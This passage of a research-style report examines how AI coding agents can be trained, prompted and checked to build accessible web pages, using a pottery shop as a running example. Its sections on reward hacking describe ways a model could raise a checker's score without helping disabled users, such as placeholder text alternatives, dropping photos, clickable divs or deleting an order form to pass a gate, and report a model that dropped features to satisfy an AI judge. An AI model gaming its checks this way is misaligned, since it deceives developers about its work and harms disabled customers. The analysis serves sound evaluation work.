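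Software can also operate a screen reader and record what it would speak. In *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility*, Clarke and Mehrnezhad (2026) tested 2,061 websites this way with the screen reader NVDA. NVDA could read 95% of the cookie notices they found, but only 42% had descriptive button labels, and it announced only 39% as soon as the page loaded. A blind visitor could easily miss a notice that her screen reader can read. This method took under three minutes per site and is closer to her experience than a list of violations is, but it cannot show whether she would understand the choice she was offered.

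| Test | Good evidence that | Poor evidence that |
|---|---|---|
| Automated checker | A particular fault exists, or a new version has fewer detectable faults | The page has no barriers |
| Expert audit | The page breaks a criterion that needs human judgement | The page conforms, if only one expert has looked |
| Screen-reader transcript | The screen reader announces a control, and when | A person would understand it |
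| Test with a few disabled people | A barrier exists, and how it disrupts a task | Most similar people could finish the task |
| Controlled study with many people | One version works better for the groups that took part | It works better for other groups or other tasks |

For the pottery shop, it makes sense to run the checker first. The checker can catch problems like a button with no name, which leaves the blind tester more time to find problems it would miss, like delivery charges that nobody can find.

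## What happens when a checker's score becomes the training reward?

A developer can also run a checker on thousands of practice pages during training and turn the results into the reward. The model should then write pages with fewer detectable faults even when nobody asks for accessible ones, but it may also learn any other habit that lowers the fault count. *A11yn* (Yoon, Cho and colleagues, 2025) used axe-core this way, and seems to be the only published study that rewards a language model based on a web accessibility checker's results.

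### How A11yn trains a model

Yoon and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small open coding model. GPT-4o-mini wrote 6,800 practice requests in 68 categories, from health to card games. For each request, the model in training writes six pages. A program opens each one in a headless browser, which runs without a visible window, and axe-core counts the faulty elements at each of its four severity levels. The counts determine the reward:

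```
penalty = 0.1 × minor + 0.2 × moderate + 0.3 × serious + 0.4 × critical
reward  = 2.0 − penalty        (0 if the penalty exceeds 2.0)
```

The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares the six pages only with each other. As in Chi and colleagues' training, a page's score, called its advantage, is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation. Training makes the code of pages with a positive advantage more likely and the code of pages with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the model writes these six versions of the pottery shop's page:

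| Version of the page | Penalty | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detected faults | 0 | 2.0 | +1.6 |
| "Buy" button has no accessible name | 0.4 | 1.6 | +1.1 |
| 4 captions in pale grey | 1.2 | 0.8 | +0.1 |
| 7 captions in pale grey | 2.1 | 0 | −0.9 |
| 60 captions in pale grey | 18 | 0 | −0.9 |
| 5 photos have no text alternative | 2.0 | 0 | −0.9 |

The page with the nameless button gets the second-highest score, so training would make the agent more likely to produce its code, even though a blind customer may be unable to buy anything on that page.

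GRPO also subtracts a penalty when the model drifts from a frozen copy of the original model. The penalty depends on the KL divergence, which measures how much the two models' predictions for the next piece of code differ. It is meant to keep the model from losing its general ability to write web pages as training increases its reward. Yoon and colleagues gave the penalty a weight of only 0.001, so it restrains the model weakly.

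### Fewer faults, according to the same checker

Yoon and colleagues tested the trained model on 300 new requests derived from screenshots of real web pages. Neither the requests nor the standing instructions asked for accessibility. The main measure, the inaccessibility rate, is a weighted count of faults divided by the number of elements on the pages. Minor faults count as 1, moderate as 2, serious as 3 and critical as 4.

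| Measure | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccessibility rate | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Content outside any landmark | 894 | 143 |
| Text with low contrast | 702 | 418 |
| No single main landmark | 164 | 17 |
| Links without a name | 129 | 47 |
| Critical faults of all kinds | 40 | 24 |
| Appearance, out of 5 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

A landmark is a marked region of the page, such as the navigation or the main content, that a screen-reader user can jump to. GPT-4.1 gave the appearance grades based on screenshots.

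The paper reports a weighted fault score of 1,918 for the trained model, but its own counts for that model (231 moderate, 481 serious and 24 critical faults) give a weighted score of 2,001. The other models' scores match their counts to within a point. The error makes little difference, because the corrected score is 63% below the original model's 5,392, compared with the reported 64%.

The two landmark rules account for just over half of the fall in the weighted score, and the paper's appendix lists both as best practices, not WCAG requirements. With those rules excluded, the score fell by about 49%. They are also easy to satisfy, since a model can put everything on the page inside a single `<main>` element. That doesn't help a blind customer if the menu is inside too, because jumping to the main content takes her back to the top of the page.

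The 40% fall in low-contrast text and the 64% fall in links without names are better evidence that users benefit. They show that a small model can learn to avoid some real barriers without being told to in each request. The test requests were new, so the model had not simply memorised good answers.

But the evaluation uses the same checker as the reward, axe-core, with the training weights multiplied by ten. It shows that training reduced the violations the reward penalized, but it would miss any harm that axe-core cannot detect. No disabled person tried the pages, and the paper reports no test of whether the controls on them worked. Yoon and colleagues had also told GPT-4o-mini to focus the practice requests on static elements and leave out interactivity. A11yn is therefore weak evidence about menus, dialogs and order forms, where many keyboard problems occur.

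The trained model had a lower inaccessibility rate than GPT-4.1 (0.27) and Claude Sonnet 4 (0.29). Those models date from 2025, and developers have since replaced them several times, so the comparison is weak evidence about current coding agents.

### Which pages earn the most

A page with five critical faults or seven serious ones gets a reward of zero, and so does any worse page. Fixing 50 of 60 pale captions therefore doesn't change the reward. If all six pages in a group get zero, their rewards don't differ, so the model learns nothing about accessibility from that request.

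Early in training, many pages probably reached the penalty limit and received zero reward. The original model's weighted score on the test requests implies an average penalty of 1.8 per page, just short of the limit. Claude Sonnet 4's score implies an average of 4.1, because its pages had about three times as many elements. A developer who applied this reward to a stronger model that writes longer pages could get mostly zeros.

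The severity weights also differ only slightly. A page with two pale captions loses 0.6 and a page whose "Buy" button has no accessible name loses 0.4, so a small nuisance to some customers counts for more than a barrier that stops others from buying. *AIMAC*, a benchmark that counts a critical fault as 5 points and a serious one as 2, would reverse the ranking of these two pages. Yoon and colleagues call their scale arbitrary but expect it to make the model remove severe faults first. In the test, critical faults fell by 40%, serious ones by 51% and moderate ones by 80%. Critical faults were so rare that they made up only 3% of the original model's weighted score, so fixing them could improve the reward only slightly.

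The reward counts faults without dividing by the size of the page, so shorter pages tend to score higher. Even a page with a title, a declared language and a `<main>` element containing only the heading "Pottery" could earn the full 2.0, because no part of the reward depends on whether the page does what the requester asked.

A11yn's pages did not collapse in this way, since their appearance grade did not fall. They may have become slightly shorter. The paper doesn't report page lengths, but dividing each weighted score by the inaccessibility rate gives about 47 elements per page before training and 43 to 45 after. Allowing for rounding, the reduction is between 2% and 14%, which could explain only a small part of the fall in faults.

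### Possible and observed shortcuts

When a model raises its reward in a way that its developers did not want, researchers call it reward hacking. A checker offers several opportunities:

- **Meaningless names.** A missing text alternative costs 0.4, and "image" costs nothing. Calò and colleagues warn that rewarding high axe-core scores may teach models to write such attributes.
- **Omission.** A shop page without photos has no photos that lack a description.
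- **Unrecognised controls.** If the potter's "Buy" control is a nameless native button, it costs 0.4. If it is a clickable div, axe-core's rule for button names ignores it.
- **Uncertain results.** axe-core usually returns "incomplete" for text on top of a photograph, and the reward counts only violations.

Nobody seems to have reported any of these possibilities in A11yn's output, and the paper doesn't describe a search for them. The closest thing to an example is the paper's opening illustration, which may not show real output. Its improved page keeps a link that reads "Click this link!" and gives an arrow the new text alternative "Right arrow icon", although the arrow links to the next page. The rule for links tests only whether a link has text, so the drop in nameless links can't support Yoon and colleagues' conclusion that the model now writes descriptive ones.

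Some shortcuts are more likely than others, because GRPO can only strengthen what the model already sometimes writes. Clickable divs are common in human code, so they will turn up among the practice pages, and training could make them more frequent. Matuzović's trick of making a page transparent with an unusual CSS property will almost never turn up by chance.

To look for likely ways an agent could raise its score without improving accessibility, a researcher could count photos, links, native buttons, clickable divs and the checker's "incomplete" results on the same 300 pages before and after training. People who use screen readers could then judge a sample of the accessible names.

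Researchers have observed reward hacking with other rewards for web pages. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to write web pages, mostly small browser games, and rewarded it for how well an AI agent could use them. The model learned to simplify the visual design and drop features, keeping a few interactions that were easy to verify. The pages worked better, but the judge largely failed to detect that they looked worse, even though it also saw screenshots. This is decent evidence that a model will give up qualities its reward barely measures during training, but it doesn't show how often that happens when the reward comes from an accessibility checker.

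### Counting shares instead of faults

Some of A11yn's problems come from its formula and are easy to fix. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), a study from the University of Hong Kong and Microsoft Research, trains a small model to write temporary forms, for example for changing a flight booking. Its reward includes accessibility as a multiplier:

```
reward = 0.20 + 0.80 × Q × A

Q = quality from 0 to 1, as graded by an LLM judge
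A = 1 − 0.5 × P
P = weighted share of labels and controls with a fault, from 0 to 1
```

P is based on checks for three faults: labels that are not plain text, labels that are too long, and drop-down menus that are not linked to their labels. A form with a quality of 0.8 earns 0.84 if it has no faults and 0.76 if none of its drop-down menus is linked to a label. A form of perfect quality that fails all three checks throughout earns 0.60, the same as a faultless form with a quality of 0.5.

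A longer form doesn't lose points just for having more controls, and each repair raises the reward, no matter how many faults remain. Forms that fail earlier get small rewards that differ by failure, such as 0.02 for the wrong format and 0.10 for code that doesn't render, so the model can learn from partial progress. A form with almost no content gets 0.15, which removes the incentive to write a nearly blank page. But like Huq and colleagues' score, this reward rises if the model pads the form with harmless elements.

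These checks were designed to help a language model rather than disabled people. During development, the model played the user and filled in the forms with a script, and faulty labels interfered with this. Labels that help a script often help a screen reader too, but not always. The checks penalise any label of more than five words, including "Delivery postcode, for example BS1 4DJ", which some customers would find useful. The paper measures whether the task ended with the correct database entry, and its reward changed in several ways at once, so its results don't show what the accessibility multiplier contributed.

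### Other checkers and LLM judges

The easiest way to improve A11yn's evaluation would be to keep one checker out of training and use it only for testing, which takes a few seconds per page. Huq and colleagues already ran IBM's checker and QualWeb alongside axe-core on their 90 sites. If axe-core found 60% fewer faults after training and the other two found only 10% fewer, the model would have learned axe-core's peculiarities. But checkers miss some of the same faults, so the potter's div might pass all three. A developer who keeps choosing the model that does best on the held-out checker is also indirectly training on it.

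*AIMAC* draws the details of its prompts at random from large pools, so developers can't train a model on the exact requests, but they can still train it on axe-core. The site encourages developers to run axe-core on their models' pages in the same way as the benchmark does, and calls a perfect score "table stakes". That is sensible if the aim is to remove the simplest faults, but readers would then learn less from the benchmark about the faults that remain.

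LLM judges could assess meaning, and Calò and colleagues propose using them as a reward. In their tests, Gemini found the most planted faults but varied the most when it judged the same page repeatedly, while GPT-4o was the most consistent but found the fewest faults.

Unstable scores are a particular problem for GRPO. If six pages are equally good and a judge scores them between 80 and 84 at random, dividing by the standard deviation turns these meaningless differences into full-sized advantages. Over thousands of requests, random errors mostly cancel out, although they slow training. A consistent error, such as always preferring longer descriptions, does not cancel out, so the model will learn to write long descriptions.

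In *Identifying Accessibility Data Gaps in CodeGen Models*, Gustafson describes trying an LLM judge on code written by GPT-4. He got poor results even with a detailed rubric and went back to reviewing the code by hand. Training a specialised judge may work better. In *Learning to Detect UI Principle Violations via Reinforcement Learning*, Mehta, Alse and colleagues (2026) planted known faults in clean pages written by a language model, producing about 10,000 examples. They used these to train a small vision-language model to detect violations of 19 principles, drawn from WCAG 2.2, research on deceptive design and theories of perception. Its F1 score, which falls if a judge misses faults or raises false alarms, rose from 36% to 84%. The model is small enough to run many times during training, and the researchers suggest using it as a reward. Since it learned from planted faults, it would be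 worth testing on ordinary pages first.

### Rewarding completed tasks

A reward could also depend on whether a customer can buy the mug without a mouse. A script would press Tab until it reached "Buy", press Enter and check that the mug is in the basket. A clickable div would fail, and so would a page without a "Buy" button, so neither shortcut would earn the reward any more. A stricter version would find the controls only through what a screen reader announces. Valid code doesn't always work with a screen reader. In a study that Aljedaani and Mollik reviewed, 96% of ChatGPT 3.5's code samples were valid, but only 56% worked with one.

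A person or a model has to write a task for each request, and the tests take time. A11yn's training involved 6,800 requests, with six pages per request and two passes through the data, for a total of 81,600 pages. Clarke and Mehrnezhad's screen-reader test of cookie notices took just under three minutes per site. At that rate, A11yn's training would need about 4,000 hours of testing, or a little under two days on 100 machines. A large developer could do this easily, but it would be a burden for a university group.

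Disabled people could not test every page. Huq and colleagues' blind testers each tried six sites in a 90-minute session. At that rate, testing 81,600 pages would take 13,600 sessions and more than $800,000 in gift cards, even if only one person tried each page.

*When Interfaces Speak* uses full tasks to correct the reward, so it doesn't have to run them on every page. The researchers had the simulated user complete a sample of forms and checked whether each booking or order came out right. Claude Opus 5 then compared these outcomes with the rewards, looked for patterns such as high rewards for forms that could not submit the right value, and rewrote the scoring rules. Before accepting a new version, it rescored stored forms to see whether the new rules fitted the outcomes better.

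The same procedure could work with disabled testers. They could try a few dozen practice pages at several points during training, and the developer could look for pages that earned a high reward but that the testers could not use. If these pages contained clickable divs, the developer would add a keyboard test to the reward. A few testers would miss many of the rarer problems, but they could catch a shortcut that has spread to many pages.

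Recordings of people using pages can also serve as training material. In *Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) collected 355 recordings of 24 people using 200 generated websites. A coding agent revised the sites to fix the problems the recordings revealed, and the researchers trained two models on the improved versions. Across the models they tested, this improved usability more than critiques based on code inspection, automated interaction or people's explicit comments. The study concerns general usability rather than accessibility, but it suggests that a few dozen people can influence a model without scoring every page.

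### Combining several rewards

Tsai and colleagues' experiments with VisRL showed that training only on appearance or only on tests neglects the other, and the same probably holds for accessibility. Developers can combine rewards in several ways, each with a drawback.

If developers add the accessibility and appearance rewards together, a page can make up for a button that has no accessible name with better typography. The weights determine how much visual quality offsets an accessibility barrier, and there is little to base them on, as Yoon and colleagues' arbitrary scale shows. Tsai and colleagues also give a small bonus for richer code, to discourage pages that look acceptable but do very little. Adding this bonus to A11yn's reward would counter the advantage of short pages, though it might also encourage needless complexity.

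A multiplier, as in *When Interfaces Speak*, reduces the reward for visual quality when a page is inaccessible. A gate goes further and gives zero reward to any page that fails a condition. *ReLook* (2025), which trains a model with a judge that evaluates screenshots, gives zero to pages that don't render. This prevents broken code from earning a reward, but rewards were scarce early in training, when only about 40% of pages rendered.

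An accessibility gate would be harder to train with at first. Without accessibility instructions, the models in Microsoft's test passed 12% of the time on average. If a model wrote six pages for each request, and each page had an independent 12% chance of passing, all six would fail for 46% of requests (0.88 to the power of 6), and the model would learn nothing from those requests. The true share would be higher because pages written for the same request tend to have the same faults. A developer could start with a multiplier and introduce the gate once most pages pass.

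Wang and colleagues stopped the loss of visual quality by comparing each page with a reference page from a stronger model. The reward fell if the new page looked clearly worse than the reference and didn't change if it looked better. The model's pages continued to work better. Accessibility training could use a similar safeguard for looks and function, so that the model can't gain by removing the photos or the order form. But someone has to generate the reference pages, and a reference with clickable divs would be a poor guide to accessibility.

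### Do developers train their models on accessibility?

A11yn appeared in October 2025, and no direct successor seems to have followed in 2026. *When Interfaces Speak* comes closest, with its three checks on labels. Wang and colleagues' survey of recent training methods for web pages lists rewards for visual quality, working functions and meeting written rubrics, but none specifically for accessibility. *a11y-public-coder* (2026) is a pair of small open models for people who build public-sector websites. They target WCAG 2.2 level AA and cover testing with the checkers axe-core and Siteimprove Alfa, but they are specialised tools that a requester would have to seek out.

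No major AI company appears to have said publicly that it trains its models on accessibility. OpenAI's *Marco Salsiccia builds accessible apps with Codex* profiles a blind accessibility advisor to the company who has released several apps he built with its coding agent. The profile is about what he made, so it is not evidence that his judgement enters the model's training. Companies rarely publish their training rewards, so some may already use a checker's score without saying so. Such a reward could explain GPT-5.2 Codex's good result on *AIMAC*, but so could cleaner training code or a preference for simple pages.

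## Do accessibility instructions and checks during the coding task work?

Since the potter can't count on a model's training to make her shop accessible, much of the help for her customers has to come while the agent is building it. There are several ways to provide it, and they differ mainly in who has to remember:

| Intervention | What happens | Who has to remember |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence in the request | The potter types "make it accessible" | The requester, every time |
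| Rule file | The coding tool adds a file of standing rules to every session in the project | Whoever sets up the project |
| Skill | The agent sees a short description of the Skill and opens the full file if the task seems to match | Whoever installs it, and then the agent |
| Checker feedback | A program scans the page, and the agent gets a list of faults to repair | Whoever sets up the scan |
| Gate | The tool refuses to publish the page until it passes the scan | Nobody, after someone has set it up |

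### A sentence in the request

Microsoft's *A11y LLM Eval* added one sentence, "All output MUST be accessible", to the same 32 tasks, and the average pass rate of eight models rose from 12% to 37%. The sentence was in a rule file, but any requester could type it. Its effect depended heavily on the model. GPT-5.5's pass rate rose from 18% to 64%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose only from 6% to 9%.

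The sentence helped most with features that a model can add without measuring anything. All 160 shopping pages built without it lacked a link for skipping the navigation, compared with about a third of those built with it. Contrast improved much less, because a model has to calculate it from the colours. The share of samples with low-contrast text fell from 41.6% to 35.0%.

Older models sometimes did worse when told about accessibility. Suh, Tafreshipour and colleagues (2025), in *Human or LLM?*, had GPT-4o and a Qwen model rebuild parts of ten real websites from written summaries of the original code. They measured the inaccessibility rate, the share of elements at risk of a fault that had one. When they told GPT-4o to follow accessibility guidelines, its rate on IBM's checker rose from 0.347 to 0.386. Adding examples of right and wrong code raised it to 0.449, and asking the model to review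 its own work gave 0.381.

I would not read much into the first of these increases. The rate on Flutter's site rose from 0.170 to 0.630, and without that site the average falls slightly, from 0.366 to 0.359. The method also made conflicts likely, because the models rewrote small blocks of code without seeing the rest of the page, whereas an agent that writes the whole shop can check whether a label it refers to exists.

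A more basic problem is that people don't ask for accessibility. In the first study by Mowar and colleagues, even the two programmers who had heard of WCAG never asked Copilot for accessible code. Participants asked for visible changes, such as a grey background for a form. Some got accessibility advice by accident. One wanted images that would do better in search engines, and Copilot supplied code with a placeholder for the text alternative. Some participants pasted such code and submitted images with an empty text alternative. Checkers don't flag this, because an empty alternative is also the correct way to mark a decorative image.

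### A rule file

Microsoft also tested a longer set of rules, which raised the average pass rate to 60%. Under these rules, the agent should prefer native buttons to ARIA, meet numerical limits for contrast and follow set keyboard behavior in menus and dialogs. The strongest models followed the rules well, with GPT-5.5 passing 89% of the time and GPT-5.4 84%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed only 21% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 19%.

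Rules of this kind take up room in every session, even when the task has nothing to do with web pages. On these tasks, the agents read 50% more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write, and that users usually pay for) than without instructions. With the one-sentence version, they read 11% more.

The rules also cover many of the things that Microsoft tests, including a "Skip to main content" link, a caption on each group of checkboxes, help text that the code connects to its field, and a visible sign on required fields. These features help disabled people, and developers are right to ask for them. But a single line can matter a lot to the result. None of the shopping pages built by default had a skip link, so none could pass, however good the rest of the page was. (WCAG also accepts other ways to skip repeated content.) The gain would probably be smaller on requirements that neither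 the rules nor the tests mention.

### A Skill

A Skill can be much longer than a rule file, because the agent opens only the parts it needs. Microsoft's Skill has a main checklist and separate files on subjects such as forms, keyboard focus and tables. While writing a page, the agents seem to have loaded only about 14% of the Skill's text. This saves tokens, but the Skill helps only if the agent opens it. Microsoft's description of the Skill therefore begins with "MUST BE USED for any UI work".

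With the Skill, the models passed 82% of the time. Microsoft then asked them to run accessibility tests on the page and fix the problems they found, which raised the average to 86%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gained the most, rising 88.1 percentage points from about 8% to about 96%. The average gain was 74.6 points.

| Model | Default | One sentence | Longer rules | Skill, first version | Skill, after review |
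|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 18% | 64% | 89% | 86% | 89% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 8% | 53% | 75% | 91% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 9% | 21% | 76% | 83% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3% | 11% | 19% | 52% | 56% |
| Average of all eight | 12% | 37% | 60% | 82% | 86% |

GPT-5.5 did no better with the Skill than with the rule file, while Sonnet 4.6 went from 21% to 83%. A team that uses a strong model might not need a Skill. The review added about four points on average, a small gain given that it used about twice as many tokens as writing the page with the Skill.

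Huq and colleagues tested Skills that other people had published. They found 3,658 on GitHub whose main purpose was web accessibility. Among the 50 most popular, almost all waited for the user to ask for them by prompt or command, so a requester who installs one usually still has to remember it. The researchers picked two and rewrote their descriptions so that the agent would open them by itself after building the site:

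- a general Skill for auditing a site, with guidance, sample code and links to tools
- a specialised Skill for contrast, with three scripts that calculate it

They then repeated 24 of their 90 website builds with each Skill, using the same request, agent, model and effort setting. The 24 covered the whole range of default scores.

| Measure | No Skill | General Skill | Contrast Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
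| Accessibility score, out of 100 | 88.06 | 92.13 | 92.56 |
| Elements with a contrast fault | 12.53% | 4.60% | 3.98% |
| Functional tests passed | 97.44% | 78.43% | 94.27% |
| Runs in which the agent checked accessibility | 0 of 24 | 11 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
| Tokens per site | 2.84 million | 4.36 million | 4.01 million |

Both gains in the accessibility score were statistically significant, but no site became free of detected faults. With the general Skill, 19 sites improved and five got worse. All eight travel journals and seven of the eight meal planners improved, but only four of the eight course catalogues did. A single requester may not notice a gain of four points, since two builds from the same request can easily differ by more than that.

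The two Skills did about equally well on contrast, which is surprising because only one was about contrast. The agents did use that Skill's scripts, for 157 of their 166 accessibility checks. The general Skill seems to have worked more through the agents' choice of colours than through measurement.

Developers have complained anecdotally that agents ignore their instructions, and this experiment measured a similar problem. With the general Skill, every run with a readable summary of the model's reasoning mentioned accessibility, yet the agents checked accessibility in fewer than half of the runs. Agents appear less likely to skip ready-made scripts than advice, so a Skill for the potter's shop should probably include a script that tries to buy a mug with the keyboard.

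### Why one Skill gained 75 points and another gained four

Most of the difference comes from the size of what the agents built and how the researchers scored it. Microsoft counts the single components and pages that have no detected faults, while Huq and colleagues score how much of a whole application is faulty.

Take the earlier example of a page with 20 parts, each with an independent 10% chance of a fault. Suppose a Skill reduces that chance to 1%:

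| Measure | Without the Skill | With the Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Parts without a fault | 90% | 99% |
| Components with 20 parts that pass | 12% | 82% |
| Applications with 500 parts that pass | 0% | 0.7% |

The same improvement raises a score by nine points and the pass rate of a small component by 70 points, but it barely raises the pass rate of an application.

The two studies' results are more similar when measured as the share of faults removed. Microsoft's one-sentence instruction cut the average number of failures per sample by a third, from 3.93 to 2.63, while the pass rate tripled. The general Skill in the other study closed about a third of the gap between the default score and 100 and removed nearly two thirds of the contrast faults.

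Some of the difference may still be real. Microsoft's guidance and tests come from the same project, while Huq and colleagues used Skills written by third parties and three checkers. Microsoft's agents could also read the Skill before they wrote any code. In the other experiment, the agents consulted a Skill after building the site, when a repair means changing code that already works.

### Sites that stopped working

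The general Skill lowered the share of functional tests that passed by 19 percentage points, which would be a large loss for a four-point gain in accessibility. The contrast Skill lowered it by about three points, with less consistent results. The meal planners did worst, passing 62.5% of their tests with the general Skill, down from 93.06%.

The averages suggest that most of these sites worked and a few did not work at all. The planners averaged 62.5%, which is what we would see if three of the eight failed every test and the other five passed every test. The travel journals averaged 87.5%, which fits one total failure among eight. The catalogues' average also fits one total failure, plus three failed tests on other sites. That makes about five broken sites out of 24. Other combinations could give the same averages, and the test script may have caused some of the failures.

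If this is right, the loss is easier to deal with than a general decline in quality. The potter would notice if her shop didn't open, and she could ask the agent to fix it. Running a simple test after each accessibility repair to check that the site still works would catch the problem even earlier.

It also raises a doubt about the accessibility scores. The checkers scanned each site while a script used it, so on a broken site they may never have reached the forms and tables where faults tend to appear, and the site could have scored too well. The contrast Skill raised the accessibility score just as much while breaking far less, which is some evidence that this isn't the main reason scores rose. Comparing only the sites that passed their functional tests would settle the question.

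### Repairs that cause new faults

With the general Skill, several agents gave buttons longer and more helpful accessible names but dropped the words on the screen. In the pottery's basket, each mug might have a "Remove" button, and a blind customer who lists the buttons would hear "Remove" five times. An agent could write a more specific name in either of these ways:

```html
<!-- clear to a screen-reader user, but "Click Remove" may find nothing -->
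<button aria-label="Delete blue mug from basket">Remove</button>

<!-- works for both -->
<button aria-label="Remove blue mug from basket">Remove</button>
```

A screen reader announces the `aria-label` in place of the visible word, so with both versions the blind customer hears which mug she is about to remove. The first version may not work for a speech-input user who says "Click Remove", and it breaks the WCAG criterion "Label in Name". Of the 90 default sites, 36 broke the same criterion.

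Here the two customers' needs conflict only because the agent chose its words carelessly. Microsoft's longer rules address this by requiring the accessible name to contain the visible text, as in "Remove item: Socks". Mismatches fell from 18 of 280 samples to one on seven versions of a contact form, but rose from one to seven, out of nearly 160, on a task with a single checkbox. The increase is small enough to be chance, but the remaining mismatches show that the agent doesn't always follow the rule.

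Other repairs go wrong in similar ways. With Microsoft's one-sentence instruction, nameless buttons disappeared from the samples, but the share of samples with ARIA attributes on elements that don't support them rose from 0.4% to 1.2%. Suh and colleagues also found that instructions led to new ARIA faults. A model told to make a page accessible, but not what is wrong with it, may add attributes wherever they seem to fit.

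### Reports that go back to the agent

Suh and colleagues designed their system, FeedA11y, to prevent this. It works as follows:

1. A model writes the code without any mention of accessibility.
2. A second model reviews the code and writes a report of the faults. It has a checker's rules, test procedures based on WCAG and the styles that apply to each element.
3. The first kind of model gets the report and repairs only the faults listed in it, reasoning about each one before changing the code.
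4. The cycle repeats until nothing changes, for at most three rounds.

The report therefore comes from an LLM judge that follows a checker's rules, and the judge can make mistakes that the checker itself would not. To keep the test fair, Suh and colleagues used the rules of one checker for repairs and the other checker for grading. The table gives the average inaccessibility rates, where lower is better:

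| Code | IBM's checker, GPT-4o | IBM's checker, Qwen | QualWeb, GPT-4o | QualWeb, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's original code | 0.425 | 0.425 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Model, no mention of accessibility | 0.347 | 0.348 | 0.105 | 0.113 |
| Model with FeedA11y | 0.292 | 0.300 | 0.112 | 0.107 |

Feedback reduced the rate by about 15% for both models when measured with IBM's checker, but when measured with QualWeb, it helped Qwen a little and made GPT-4o's code slightly worse. About two thirds of GPT-4o's improvement on IBM's checker came from one site, Django's. Qwen's gain is more convincing, because nine of its ten sites improved.

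Suh and colleagues also removed parts of the reviewer's and repairer's information to see which mattered. Removing the styles raised the inaccessibility rate by 15%, while removing the descriptions of the guidelines raised it by only 1%. The styles probably mattered more because low contrast made up 80% of the violations that IBM's checker found, and a model can't work out contrast without the colours. These models seem to have already learned the rules but lacked facts about the page.

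An agent in 2026 can run a real checker and read its output, as the agents in Microsoft's review step did. But the Skill recommends axe-core, which Microsoft also uses for grading, so some of the gain in that step may come from fixing the specific issues axe-core detects. Using one checker only for grading, as Suh and colleagues did, would be an easy improvement.

Repairing an existing page may be easier than it sounds, at least for faults that a checker can detect. Suh and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which ChatGPT fixed about 70% of the violations in its own code and in other people's projects. The remaining 30% are still a serious problem if they affect a button that a customer needs to press.

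### Reports that go to a person

Some repairs need information that only the requester has, such as which mug is in a photograph or what the photograph is meant to show. Mowar and colleagues took this into account when they built CodeA11y, a Copilot extension with three parts. The first writes accessible code by default, assuming the programmer knows nothing about accessibility. The second suggests repairs based on an automated checker's error log. The third reminds the programmer of remaining steps, such as describing an image.

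They tested it with 20 new participants, nearly all students and mostly unfamiliar with WCAG. Each participant edited one website with plain Copilot and another with CodeA11y, which the researchers presented as a general coding assistant. The researchers scored each result as unacceptable (0), average (1) or good (2):

| Task | Copilot | CodeA11y |
|---|---|---|
| Label the fields of a form | 0.5 | 1.5 |
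| Give a button enough contrast in every state | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Describe an image | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Label links | 1.7 | 2.0 |

The paper reports the first three differences as significant. Its figures are consistent with one-sided tests, which check only for improvement, with ten people per tool on each task. With the more common two-sided test, only the difference in form labels would be significant. The other two are still plausible, but a larger study would have to confirm them.

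CodeA11y did best on work it could finish itself. It added form labels that participants hadn't asked for and mostly didn't notice. When the researchers asked whether they had learned any new coding practices, only four of the 20 participants mentioned accessibility.

The reminders did much less. Early participants missed them because the pop-ups vanished quickly, so the researchers switched to windows that stayed open until someone closed them. Participants read the first few and then closed the rest without reading them. No one who used CodeA11y left an image description empty, but half of its users wrote one that conveyed nothing useful. A checker would accept those descriptions, so the reminders may have replaced missing descriptions with useless ones, which are harder to detect. Some participants also deleted accessibility features while adjusting how the page looked.

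The potter would probably do the same. She wants to open her shop, and a window about "alternative text" is in the way. Mowar and colleagues suggest asking people to describe the picture instead. She could do that in a few seconds without knowing why the agent asked.

### Blocking delivery until the page passes

With a gate, the coding tool runs the checker after the agent's last change and won't publish the page while certain faults remain. This doesn't rely on the agent's or the requester's good will, and the agent can't ignore the gate unless it can switch it off. Microsoft's Skill applies the same idea as advice, which an agent can ignore. Under the Skill, any edit after a passing test invalidates the test, so the agent must run it again.

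There seems to be no published experiment on accessibility gates for coding agents, but other results suggest how strict one could be. All 48 of Huq and colleagues' sites built with a Skill had detected faults, so a gate that required a perfect result would have blocked every site, for differences between greys that hardly anyone could see as well as for buttons without names. In Microsoft's test, about 14% of samples still failed after the review.

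A gate also gives the agent a reason to look for the easiest way to pass. Matuzović got his unusable page past Lighthouse by replacing the native controls it had flagged, and an agent that has failed the scan four times might remove the order form to pass. It would be safer to block only a few serious faults, such as a control with no name, and to require that a script can still buy a mug using the keyboard. The tool could report other faults without blocking the work.

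### Help that nobody has to request

All these results come from cases where someone had already decided that accessibility matters. The requesters who most need the help are the least likely to look for it. The potter doesn't know that her "Buy" button is missing from the accessibility tree, so she has no reason to search GitHub for a Skill.

Microsoft's averages give a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose one requester in 20 installs the accessibility Skill and runs the review, while the rest do nothing. The pass rate over everyone's pages would then be:

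```
0.95 × 12% + 0.05 × 86% = 15.7%
```

If the coding tool added the sentence "All output MUST be accessible" for everyone, the pass rate would be 37%. About a third of all requesters would have to use the Skill to match that. A weak default can therefore do more good than a much stronger tool that people have to find. The default instruction adds only 11% to the tokens that the agent reads.

Huq and colleagues recommend going further and giving coding agents an accessibility Skill by default, together with functional tests. The tests are essential because, if the general Skill really broke about five sites in 24, installing it for everyone would leave many requesters with a shop where nobody can buy anything. A company that makes a coding agent could start with the short sentence and a contrast script, and add longer guidance once it has shown that sites built with that guidance still work.

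## How could people who never rate be represented in training and evaluation?

A default instruction can make the potter's shop more accessible without anyone consulting her customers, but someone still has to decide what it should require and judge whether the finished pages work. A developer could add disabled people to its pool of raters, but whom it needs and how it should use their answers depend on what the raters are for.

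### What are raters for?

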